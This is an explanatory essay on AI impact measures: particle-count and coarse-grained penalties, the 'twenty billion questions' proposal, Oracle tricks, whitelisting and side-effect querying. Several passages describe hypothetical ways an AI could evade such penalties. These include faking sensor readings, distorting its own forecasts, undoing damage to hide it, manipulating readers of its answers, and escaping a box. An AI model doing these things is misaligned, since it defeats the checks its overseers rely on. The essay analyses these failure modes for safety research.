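# Can an AI's impact be bounded by limiting it to variables people understand?

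## What is an impact measure, and why not penalise every physical change?

An impact measure is a number representing how much an agent (a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them) has changed the world, compared with some reference course of events. AI safety researchers propose such measures as a safeguard. Nobody can list everything an AI system should leave alone, but a system that changes very little might leave most of those things alone anyway.

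Every action changes the world in more ways than anyone could count, down to the positions of distant atoms. Many proposals therefore penalise only changes to high-level quantities that people can understand, such as the air pressure in a city, the closing level of a stock exchange, or whether a vase is in one piece. Researchers disagree about whether that keeps the rest of the world safe. A small accident shows why anyone would accept the restriction.

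### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room. Its designers train it with reward, a number that training pushes the robot to make as large as possible, and it gets reward only for moving the box. A vase of water stands in its path. Walking round the vase takes a little longer, and breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot will probably knock it over. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not require. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, used the same example in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, and said that breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it.

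The stakes grow as systems become more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) pointed out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the goal of filtering spam from an email account is compatible with shutting down the whole internet.

Subtracting reward for breaking the vase would not stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or gouging the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. Any aspect of the room that the reward leaves out has a value of zero, so the agent will accept any amount of damage there in return for a tiny gain on the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect this with the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI research that a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.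 Designers usually have a fair idea of what the task should change, but the list of things that should stay the same has no obvious end.

Side effects, however, look similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. This similarity gave Amodei and colleagues some reason to hope that designers could add one general penalty to almost any task.

### Task reward minus impact

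Adding such a penalty is called impact regularisation, and most proposals share a form that Lindner and colleagues write roughly as follows:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote for the task. The baseline $b_t$ is the state the world would have reached by time $t$ under the reference course of events. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a penalty, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily that penalty counts against the task reward.

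The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues rejected it because the agent would then resist every change, including those caused by nature and people. Most later work compares the actual world with one in which the agent does nothing. This also has problems. For example, a robot carrying a heavy box will drop it if it suddenly does nothing.

Deviation measures vary more. Some compare the condition of things in the world. Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization* lists two approaches as the current focus of research, and both compare what the agent could still achieve.

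When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot breaks the vase, and when it is high enough, the robot never moves. Even a well-aimed penalty tends to prevent some useful work. In an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant each other favours, some of which hurt an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the overall rate of granting favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Neither method determines what $d$ should measure.

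### Counting every particle

The most literal impact measure penalises any difference from the baseline in the fine-grained state, a full physical description of the world down to the particles. Its appeal is that nobody would have to decide in advance which objects matter, because vases, forests and people all consist of particles, and an agent can't harm any of them without moving some.

Suppose first that the penalty is the share of particles in the agent's future that its action affects at all. When a robot lifts its arm, the arm's gravitational pull on everything else changes very slightly, and that change spreads outward at the speed of light, slightly shifting every particle it reaches. Any other movement has the same effect, as do the currents in the robot's own circuits. Everything an agent does or refrains from doing has a physical impact, which Armstrong and Levinstein call the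 fundamental challenge for the whole approach. The share of affected particles is therefore 1 whatever the agent does.

The table shows the effect on the robot's choice, with invented rewards and $\lambda = 5$. The baseline is a world in which nobody switched the robot on, so even a robot that stands still affects every particle.

| Course of action | Task reward | Share of particles affected | Reward minus particle penalty | Vases broken | Reward minus vase penalty |
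|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Walk round the vase | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Stand still | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The particle penalty subtracts 5 points from every option, so walking through the vase still scores highest. Raising $\lambda$ to 1,000 gives scores of −990, −991 and −1,000, which leaves the order unchanged. The penalty is saturated, meaning it has reached its maximum for every action and so cannot affect their ranking. Penalising broken vases instead ranks the careful route first.

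Changing the baseline doesn't fix the particle count. If the baseline is standing still, then standing still has a penalty of 0 and both walks still have a penalty of 1. The robot walks through the vase for any $\lambda$ below 10 and does nothing for any $\lambda$ above 10, so no setting makes it walk round the vase. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in environments that react strongly to small disturbances, where the agent either stays idle or acts with too little restraint.

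The natural fix is to measure how far each particle moves. A gravitational nudge then counts for almost nothing, while flying shards still count for something. Arbital's article *Low impact* explores a general version that defines a distance between any two outcomes, whether the agent models the world as atoms, quarks or moves on a chessboard. One worry in the article is that the penalty might work as intended throughout training only because a weak system has a crude model of the world, in which most of its actions touch only a few objects. If the system later learned enough physics to work out that each action disturbs everything, the penalty could saturate without warning, and by then the system might be too capable for anyone to correct.

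### Weather and other chaotic systems

Measuring distances would work fairly well in a sealed room with still air. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones. In the popular example, a butterfly flaps its wings and changes the weather on the other side of the world a year later.

A made-up example shows the effect on the penalty. Suppose the distance between two unrelated states of the atmosphere, such as the weather on the same date in two different years, is 100. The robot's walk across the room disturbs the air by one billionth of that, and the disturbance doubles every three days. Thirty doublings multiply it by about a billion, so after ninety days the distance from the baseline is roughly 100. An agent that steers a hurricane into a city also ends up roughly 100 from the baseline, because two states of the atmosphere can hardly differ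 by more than that. The wrecked buildings add only a little, because a city is tiny compared with the atmosphere. The penalty for crossing the room is therefore nearly the same as the penalty for destroying a city. An agent that has already incurred the full penalty for disturbing the weather also incurs no further penalty for choosing which weather to have.

One response is to count only the effects that someone could have predicted. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this should still count as low impact, since many small things could have swung such an election, and they look for measures based on what one could foresee. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also want to base the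 penalty on predictable effects. The penalty would then cover a storm three months later that the AI had planned, but not one it caused by accident.

That helps a good deal, but it makes the penalty depend on how much the agent can predict. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent with a very powerful model of physics would foresee more of its own trivial effects, and so be under more pressure to do nothing. Making the agent worse at forecasting wouldn't solve this, because it needs foresight to avoid harm. What the agent can predict also depends on the level of description. Suppose an agent releases a poison that will kill one person in a city of a million, and it can't tell which one. The expected number of deaths in the city rises by one, but each resident's chance of dying rises by only one in a million, which looks like noise.

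### Coarse-graining

The usual remedy is coarse-graining, which treats all fine-grained states that agree on certain chosen variables as the same state. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that it matters little if the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. If the chosen variables include who holds the office and whether that person is alive, all those arrangements of atoms count as the same state, and the agent isn't penalised for moving between them. Amodei and colleagues had earlier given the example of a spinning fan, which changes constantly if it is described by the position of its blades but not at all if it is described as switched on.

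There is also a practical reason for coarse-graining. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objects that existing impact measures require fully observable states, which agents in open-ended environments don't have. People do record coarse variables such as a city's rainfall and deaths, even though no instrument can record its fine-grained state.

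Lindner and colleagues point out that chaos persists even when the variables are fairly coarse, because a small disturbance can eventually alter something as ordinary as next season's weather in a particular town. If daily rainfall is a chosen variable, an agent with good forecasts may again incur a large penalty for walking across a room. A thirty-year average would smooth out such changes, but it would also leave little penalty for causing a hurricane. Suppose a city gets 1,000 millimetres of rain a year, and an agent sends it one hurricane that drops 300 millimetres. The thirty-year average rises by 10 millimetres, or 1%, which is easy to mistake for natural variation.

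Adding a second variable for storm damage would fix this case, but only because somebody already knew to worry about hurricanes. The original reason for penalising impact was that nobody can list the worries in advance. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might benefit from changing how it represents the world, in which case its designers would lose control over how coarse the description is.

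### Is low impact free of value judgements?

Impact measures are appealing largely because "few side effects" may be simpler to define than "no bad effects". Defining bad effects requires an account of human values, which are complicated and hard to state, while "few side effects" might have a compact definition that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. Krakovna told AXRP that the research is a minimal form of value alignment, in which the agent at least avoids turning everything into paperclips even if it doesn't do exactly what people want. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences.

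The objection is that "few" and "large" already depend on what people care about. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Krakovna what separates the butterfly from the deliberate hurricane in the weather case, other than that people care about one of them. She answered that a measure both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. She mentioned, with some reservations, Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The physical event is much the same whether the water is ordinary or special, but the loss matters to people only if the water is special.

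Naiff and Goel repeat an argument by Armstrong against the idea that physics might supply the right variables. Suppose designers measure impact by changes to large natural objects such as mountains and planets. An AI then calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the orbits of the planets will shift noticeably within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. This description of the world is coarse and objective, but it leaves out human lives, which matter most.

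I find no good reply to this in the literature if the aim is a measure with no human input at all.

 

Krakovna responds by accepting the human input and keeping it small. People's preferences can enter through the choice of variables or the weights on them. A separate term for low impact might make the agent's reward easier to interpret than one learned as a whole. She is not certain that this approach is easier than learning human values outright.

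Naiff and Goel give more definite reasons to think it is. A measure that overstates impact makes the agent timid but not dangerous, so designers can tolerate errors in that direction. The variables also need not be valuable in themselves. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, yet an agent that made it disappear would have disturbed things they do care about. And people who disagree about values may still agree about impact. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people differ, the designers could count an act as impactful if anyone considers it so. Since someone would object to almost any act, that rule would presumably make the agent even more timid.

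A commenter in the discussion under *Low impact* suggested training the agent to predict which changes people will call important, instead of defining impact. The size of a change would then be one clue among others. If 1% of big changes turn out to be important, a system that recognises only size can still give each big change a 1% chance of being important and ask people about it. Another participant doubted that such predictions would stay accurate once the agent could make new kinds of plans, and worried about the number of questions. Ten people who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day would review 440 items and miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th on the list.

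Krakovna credits the general form of the objection to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. A useful measure has to block catastrophes and still let the agent do its work. The particle count involves no value judgement, but it can't do both. A penalty on chosen variables isn't value-neutral, because somebody has to choose them. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that with millions or even billions of variables, they would need very little judgement about any single one.

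## How would a penalty on billions of chosen variables work?

Armstrong and Levinstein call their main proposal "twenty billion questions", after the parlour game. Designers would list an enormous number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would then lose points to the extent that switching it on changed the forecast for those facts. Its overall score is again the task score minus a weighted penalty:

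$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $R$ stands for the penalty, not the reward, and $u$ and $\mu$ replace $R_{\text{spec}}$ and $\lambda$.

The task goal has a ceiling. Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) describes an AI that earns credit for each paperclip up to a thousand and none for any more. Without a ceiling, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1 and an idle AI scores 0 on both terms. A plan then beats doing nothing only if $\mu R$ is below 1, as the safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the discussion under the post. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score near the ceiling should be fairly easy to reach, so that the AI has little to gain from drastic measures.

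The baseline is the world in which the AI never started. To make that world a real possibility, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ stands for the signal getting through and $\neg X$ for the gas blocking it. The AI can then forecast what follows from either one, as it would for any other physical event. The AI also sits in a sealed room, which is meant to hide whether it started rather than to contain it. If people could see, the news alone would make the two worlds differ. People who noticed a failed start would probably try again, so the AI would need a separate adjustment to make it disregard that.

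### From a list of variables to one number

Designers split each variable into ranges, and each combination of one range per variable is a cell. Two variables with two ranges each give four cells. In the invented example below, the AI buys shares, which makes a rise in the Shanghai stock market more likely but doesn't affect the weather in Dhaka.

| Shanghai close | Air pressure in Dhaka | Chance if the AI is off | Chance if the AI is on | Difference |
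|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | High | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| Up | Low | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| Down | High | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| Down | Low | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

The penalty is the largest difference in any cell's probability:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Here $w$ is a possible world and $V_w$ is the list of values that the variables take in it. In the example, $R$ is 0.05.

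The comparison needs cells because a complete description of a world either includes the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero either when the AI is on or when it is off. A variable too closely tied to whether the AI is on causes the same problem. The AI's own electricity use would reveal whether it was running, but the whole country's electricity use could stay on the list if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

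The formula compares forecasts rather than actual outcomes, so it doesn't penalize the AI for unpredictable effects on the weather. In the 2012 discussion, Christiano explained this with a hurricane that depends on a million small events, where changing any one of them flips the outcome. If even one of those events is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% whatever the AI does to the others. A sneeze may decide whether the hurricane comes without changing $R$. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another safety researcher, thought one predictable chain of consequences was enough to undo this benefit. He praised a commenter's example in which an AI's "yes" to a mathematical question completes a proof, which leads to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. An AI that can foresee all this has a large predicted impact, however chaotic the weather is.

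### Why so many variables, and why irrelevant ones

Io's rotation speed matters to hardly anyone, but it is on the list because an AI with the power to rebuild the solar system would probably disturb it, along with much else. The variables are there to detect an AI gaining that kind of power. Those tied to the task would do this badly, since the task is supposed to change them, and an AI could easily avoid disturbing a handful of any kind. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that gaining great power without disturbing any of a billion scattered quantities would be much harder. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and three hundred yes-or-no variables already give more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe.

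Arbital's *Safe impact measure* supports the hope that impact is simpler to define than harm by pointing out that a plan's effect on everything people care about can't be larger than its total effect. It also sets a severe standard, the Omni Test, which requires that even an AI with perfect control over every particle find no way to have a large influence on the future that the measure counts as low impact. The method in *Twenty billion questions* doesn't meet that standard. The paper concedes that an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value it liked, and the hope is to stop the AI before it gains that control.

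The variables don't need exact definitions. For example, designers could define the Shanghai close as the signal on one wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but its value would still sort worlds into cells. Nobody has to measure the variables either, because the AI works from its own best estimate of $R$.

Both conveniences could let an AI evade the penalty. It could shut the exchange and keep sending plausible prices over the wire. Armstrong had already acknowledged in his 2012 post that a system might preserve the readings without preserving the things they describe. An AI that calculates its own penalty could also lower it by distorting its own forecasts. Naiff and Goel consider such problems with the AI's model of the world as important as the choice of baseline or impact measure.

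### A test with twenty variables

A small calculation shows a more basic fault in the formula. The calculation is not from Armstrong and Levinstein, and its numbers are invented. It uses 20 yes-or-no variables, the first of which records whether everyone in Dhaka has died. If the AI stays off, the first variable is certainly "no", and the other 19 behave like independent coin tosses. If the AI starts, the first is certainly "yes", and the other 19 are as uncertain as before.

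There are $2^{20}$ cells, about a million. In the baseline, the $2^{19}$ cells with "no" in first place each have a probability of $2^{-19}$, and the rest have none. In the AI's world the two halves swap. Every cell's probability therefore changes by the same amount:

$$R = 2^{-19} \approx 0.000002$$

An AI that is certain to kill everyone in a city gets a penalty of two millionths, where the maximum is 1.

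Adding variables shrinks the penalty because $R$ can never exceed the probability of the most likely single cell in either world. Each additional coin-toss variable halves that probability and so halves the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a long list because more variables should tighten the constraint, but under this formula they loosen it. Real variables are partly linked, which slows the decline, but a hundred independent ones among the billion would make $R$ negligible.

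Raising $\mu$ doesn't fix the formula. Since $u$ can't exceed 1, any $\mu$ above 524,288 would make the massacre score worse than doing nothing in this example, but with a billion such variables, $\mu$ would need about 300 million digits. A larger $\mu$ would also penalize the wrong plans. Suppose another plan kills nobody but has one chance in a thousand of fixing the 19 coin tosses in a particular harmless pattern. The probability of that pattern's cell rises by about 0.001, so this plan incurs roughly 500 times the penalty of the massacre.

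Total variation distance handles this case correctly. It is the largest difference that two probability distributions give to the chance of any one event, from 0 to 1, and an event can cover as many cells as necessary. "Everyone in Dhaka has died" covers half a million of them. Its chance goes from 0 to 1, so the distance is 1. The same figure comes from adding up the differences over all the cells and halving the total:

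$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{20} \times 2^{-19} = 1$$

In his 2012 post, Armstrong suggested adding up the differences, which gives twice this distance. Armstrong and Levinstein switched to the largest single difference, but only as an example of a norm (a rule for turning many differences into one number) that could work. They say "softer" versions could also work, but don't say which ones.

The choice is hard because total variation distance has the opposite problem. On a long list of variables, it can be large even when every individual change is trivial. Suppose an AI shifts the chance of "yes" from 50% to 50.01% on each of a billion independent yes/no variables. No one would care about any one of these shifts, but together they raise the expected number of "yes" answers by 100,000, which is more than six standard deviations. The total variation distance is then about 0.998 out of a maximum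 of 1, so the penalty is nearly saturated again, much as it was when the variables were particles.

Comparing the forecasts one variable at a time would give 1 for the massacre and 0.0001 for the billion small shifts, which is closer to what most people would want. But this method would miss an AI that changed only how variables depend on each other, such as by making two coin tosses always agree.

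Naiff and Goel restate the proposal in another way, as the expected size of the largest gap in any variable between the actual world and the baseline. The result depends on how designers pair the two worlds. If they draw each world separately at random, at least one of the 19 coin tosses will almost always differ, and an idle AI will receive nearly the full penalty. The measure works only if both worlds have the same coin toss results.

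### Measuring impact without a list

Armstrong and Levinstein also look for measures that don't require a list of variables. One is the importance of knowing that the AI is on. If a superintelligence were rebuilding the world, that fact would matter more to any forecast than almost anything else. To put a number on this, they take a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions, which are rules that score how good a world is, and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of other facts:

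$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\ \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup \neg X) \right|$$

The penalty is the largest change that the AI's presence makes to the expected score, under any of the utility functions and given any selection $\mathcal{S}$ of the other facts.

The 2012 post describes a variant in which a low-impact AI should not change which facts matter more than others. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some intricate pattern of light and sound could hijack a human mind. If an AI is trying to take over that year, the order probably reverses.

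The utility functions still have to be chosen. The AI, or another superintelligence, could select a class $\mathcal{U}$ that probably includes what people really care about. The method then depends on human values again, through the choice of $\mathcal{U}$, and the designers have to trust a machine to make that choice.

Measuring impact by how detectable it is avoids the need for utility functions. If no record remains of some 19th-century Londoner, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, the test is whether a far more capable reasoner, examining the whole world 50 years later, could tell if anyone had ever switched the AI on. Such a reasoner might always find some trace in complete data. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine supplying the data in random portions, and measure impact by the share $\rho$ of the data that the reasoner needs before the evidence favours one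 answer by more than ten to one. This share would be tiny for an AI that had rebuilt the planet, and might be close to 1 for an AI that had only made an extra paperclip.

The formula sets $R$ equal to this share, $\rho$, which is backwards for a penalty. Subtracting $\rho$ would reward an AI for being easy to detect, so a working version would have to subtract something like $1 - \rho$.

Armstrong's post *Reduced impact AI* (2013) discusses undetectability at greater length. A commenter there suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the 50th putting everything back. People replied that light carrying evidence of those years would already have left the solar system, and that the reasoner could examine a ten-year stretch of the future instead of a single moment. These points make a cover-up very hard, but they don't address harm that leaves no trace. The same commenter noted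 that the AI could simulate human beings without restriction. Armstrong mentioned that it could undetectably make people's deaths more pleasant, and presumably it could undetectably make them worse too.

A last option compares only the shapes of the two forecasts, regardless of what they are about, on the theory that a world under an AI's control would be unusually predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI might reorganise the world around its goal and still produce a forecast with the right shape.

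### Letting useful work through

A strict penalty may leave the AI idle, because even news that it had done something might affect AI research, economic policy and philosophy. Lowering $\mu$ until the AI becomes useful is risky, since the first setting at which it acts could already be dangerous. Armstrong's designs therefore combine a restriction with a "trick", as he calls it in *The AI, the best human advisor* (2015), that allows a larger effect.

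The simplest trick exempts the AI's message. Suppose a comet is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could destroy it but don't know where to aim. If the AI fails to start, a noisy gas types out random characters in its place, and these have a minute chance of spelling the same coordinates. The penalty compares the world in which the AI sent the message $O$ with the world in which the gas happened to produce it:

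$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

The laser destroys the comet in both worlds, so saving the planet adds nothing to the penalty. Also building an army of robots would still add a lot, because the gas wouldn't have built one. Daniel Dewey pointed out that anyone who saw sensible coordinates arrive from an AI that was supposedly off would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned it on. The baseline therefore has to specify that the gas typed the message.

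The exemption leaves the message unrestricted, and a clever enough message could persuade its readers to do the damage. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong describes the result as an AI with no back channels, not a low-impact AI in the full sense. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later addressed the message by proposing two designs for an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The counterfactual Oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it, so it has no reason to manipulate the reader. The low-bandwidth Oracle can send only a limited amount of information.

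The impact measure may contribute little once the AI has a single narrow channel. In the 2012 discussion, Christiano described an AI in an insulated box, with a penalty only on its effects outside the box over the next hour. After thirty minutes its operators destroy everything except a small stored answer, which they read when the hour is up. Yudkowsky asked whether this differed from an AI with no goals beyond the hour that has a few bits of output and is then blown up. Christiano replied that the penalty also discourages the AI from breaking out within the hour to seize its reward, but he agreed that this only formalises the instruction to stay in the box.

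Another trick, which does limit the message, is to condition on an announced success. Suppose the AI's owners want it to pick one stock out of a thousand. If the AI is off, they get a random pick. A year later, if the chosen stock has done better than all the others, they announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds that contain this announcement, so a world in which the AI's advice made the owners rich must resemble one in which a lucky guess did. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best stock, which is low but not bizarre. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of something that might have happened anyway.

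The trick protects people only when success by luck is plausible. Suppose the task is to cure cancer, a random message has a one in a trillion chance of containing a cure, and the chance of a mistaken announcement of a cure is one in a million. Nearly every world in the comparison would then contain a mistaken announcement, so the penalty would favour an AI that caused one over an AI that found a cure.

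The most elaborate trick uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Alice's goal and penalty are calculated only over worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no y-coordinate and misses, so the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact and Alice gives it. Bob does the same with the roles reversed. But both AIs are actually on, so the laser destroys the asteroid. The same method can split a yes-or-no answer. One AI reports the solution to an unrelated puzzle that people can't solve, and the other reports whether that solution matches the real answer, so each report is useless without the other.

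Alice's low impact is guaranteed only in worlds where Bob is off, and he is almost certainly on. In *high impact from low impact continued* (2015), Armstrong called this a critical flaw, because Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. He suggested a further penalty if a superintelligent observer could work out from Alice's output that it mattered whether Bob was on, but left the details open.

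The arrangement also fails if the AIs can move around and see each other running, because each would have to act on an assumption it could see was false. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn a general idea of low impact from the worlds where the other AI is off, then apply it everywhere. But they know of no easy way to rule out artificial concepts such as "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if he is on", which also fit those worlds.

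The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a full mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe AI that only does mathematics could solve the problem. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, its "correct" x-coordinate might rely on a route of influence that nobody intended.

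### Low impact and low side effects

After a conversation with Krakovna, Armstrong distinguished low impact from low side effects. Both approaches can put weights on a long list of variables, but they set the weights for different purposes. Suppose an AI searching for a cure for cancer makes the surface of Venus one degree warmer. Most people would happily accept that in exchange for the cure, so an AI designed for low side effects should put very little weight on the temperature of Venus and much more on human survival and happiness. An AI designed for low impact should treat the warming as a disaster, because only an immensely powerful system could have caused it. It may therefore need to put more weight on the temperature of Venus than on anything on Earth.

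The baselines also differ. A low-impact AI can match its baseline by doing nothing, but an AI designed for low side effects may be unable to reach its baseline, which might be a world with no cancer and no terrible consequences. If so, it has to trade one departure from the baseline against another, and people may not like or even understand its trades. In Armstrong's example, the AI takes control of every human brain. This changes a few variables, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, and lets the AI direct human behaviour so that everything else ends up close to the baseline.

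## Can people say in advance which changes are allowed?

Designers could find out which changes people allow and have the agent avoid all others, so that they don't have to weigh billions of variables against each other. If a cleaning robot is allowed only to turn dirty floors into clean ones, nobody has to decide how much a vase matters compared with a carpet. But people won't answer a question about every object in a building, and they often don't know what they would allow until something has gone wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the permissions from a few examples or questions, or from the way people already live.

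### Whitelisting

A whitelist is a list of permitted changes, with everything else penalised or forbidden. *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, applied the idea to the objects an agent can see. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is, such as a 50% chance of a chair, 30% of a phone and 20% of a computer. When its action shifts probability from one class of object to another, it receives a penalty in proportion to the amount shifted, unless that transition is on the whitelist. Designers fill the whitelist by showing the agent examples, such as videos of acceptable changes.

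Suppose a robot assigns a 90% probability to an object being a vase and 10% to it being shards. After the robot walks past, it assigns 5% to vase and 95% to shards. Since 85 percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards", the penalty is 0.85 times the weight the designers chose. Mopping may move as much probability from "dirty floor" to "clean floor", but there is no penalty if the videos included mopping.

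The list can allow a change but not its reverse, so shards may become a vase but a vase may not become shards. A measure of how far particles move treats breaking and mending alike. The list also blocks some forms of cheating. For example, a robot told to find the shortest path of blue tiles might use a can of blue spray paint on the red ones. Unless someone has listed red-to-blue as an acceptable change, the robot incurs a penalty for each tile it paints.

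TurnTrout also sketched a finer version that replaces classes with a learned map on which similar objects lie close together. The penalty for changing an object from point $z_1$ to point $z_2$ then depends on the nearest permitted change:

$$D(z_1, z_2) = \min_{(a,b) \in W} \left[ d(z_1, a) + d(z_2, b) \right]$$

Here $W$ is the set of permitted changes, each with a start $a$ and an end $b$, and $d$ is the distance between two points on the map. If the examples show someone washing a white plate, the penalty for washing a cream plate is very small. The penalty for smashing the cream plate is large, because fragments are far from any clean plate on the map.

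He tested the class-based version in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, boards of at most five by five squares. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly and had no explicit penalty for breaking things. The simulated sensors gave each object's true class a probability of about 80%. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent finished every board without breaking anything when sensor noise was moderate, but failed to finish up to 10 boards when noise was highest. Every object on the boards belonged to a class the designer had already set up, so the test shows that the penalty works when the classes capture the harm, but not how often they would in a real house.

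TurnTrout named several harms that the classes would miss. Passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive destroys its contents, but the object is still a hard drive. The penalty also discounts shifts that look like sensor noise, so an agent could avoid the penalty by doing damage very slowly. It could also start something harmful, look away, and find what seems to be a new object when it looks back.

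A commenter pointed out that the timing of the penalty also causes trouble. If the penalty counts only immediate effects, the agent has no reason to prevent the vases from falling over after it has finished. If it counts later effects too, the agent may try to hold everything still, or cure a patient and then kill him, because a living patient will change many things that nobody listed. TurnTrout considered a related problem the most serious. His agent is penalised for unlisted changes no matter who makes them, so it has a reason to stop people from making them.

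### Asking about the few features that matter

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), use a prohibition instead of a penalty. They describe the world as a set of features, such as whether a carpet is clean, where a box stands and whether a door is open. The agent knows that some features are free to change and that others are locked. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until a person says otherwise. Its plan is the solution to this problem:

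$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0 \ \text{ for all } s \in S_{\text{changed}}$$

Here $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $r$ is the task reward. $S_{\text{changed}}$ contains every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. A further constraint, left out here, keeps $x$ consistent with how the world works. Under this rule, no reward can justify breaking the vase, whereas a large enough reward could outweigh a penalty.

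The rule may force the agent into a very slow plan or leave it with none, so it needs to ask which changes are allowed, but many of the possible questions would be pointless. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and either moving one of two boxes or walking round them. The robot also doesn't know whether it may change a third box or another door, but no best plan would touch them, whatever the person said about the other features. The robot finds the relevant features by planning as if it could change everything, treating whatever that plan changed as off limits, and planning again until no new features turn up.

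That can still leave too many, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask once about at most $k$ features. It chooses the set of questions $Q$ with the smallest maximum regret:

$$MR(Q) = \max_{Q',\, C} \left[ u(Q', C) - u(Q, C) \right]$$

$C$ is the set of features the person would allow the robot to change, and $u(Q, C)$ is the value of the best safe plan after the robot asks about $Q$. The maximum regret is the most value the robot could lose, under the worst possible answers, by asking about $Q$ instead of the best other set of the same size.

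An invented example with three unknown features and two questions shows how this works.

| Route | Features it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet, moving a box | Carpet, box | 3 |
| Across the carpet, round the box | Carpet | 4 |
| Through the door | Door | 5 |
| The long way round | None | 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door, even though the fastest route needs the carpet and the box and doesn't go through the door. By asking about the carpet and the door, it loses at most 1 minute, which happens if the person would also have let it move the box. If it asks about the carpet and the box but only the door is free, it has to take the long way round and loses 5 minutes compared with asking about the door. If it asks about the box and the door, it could lose 7 minutes. This happens if the carpet and the box are free and the door is locked, because the robot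 learns only that it may move the box, which is no use by itself.

The experiments ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six board with 10 randomly placed carpets. A carpet-free path always existed, but it was usually slower. The method found a best possible set of questions every time it was compared with an exhaustive search, which became impractical as the number of questions grew. A greedy method did about as well when there were few questions, and random questions did well when the robot could ask about nearly everything. The method's advantage was largest with four questions and ten relevant carpets.

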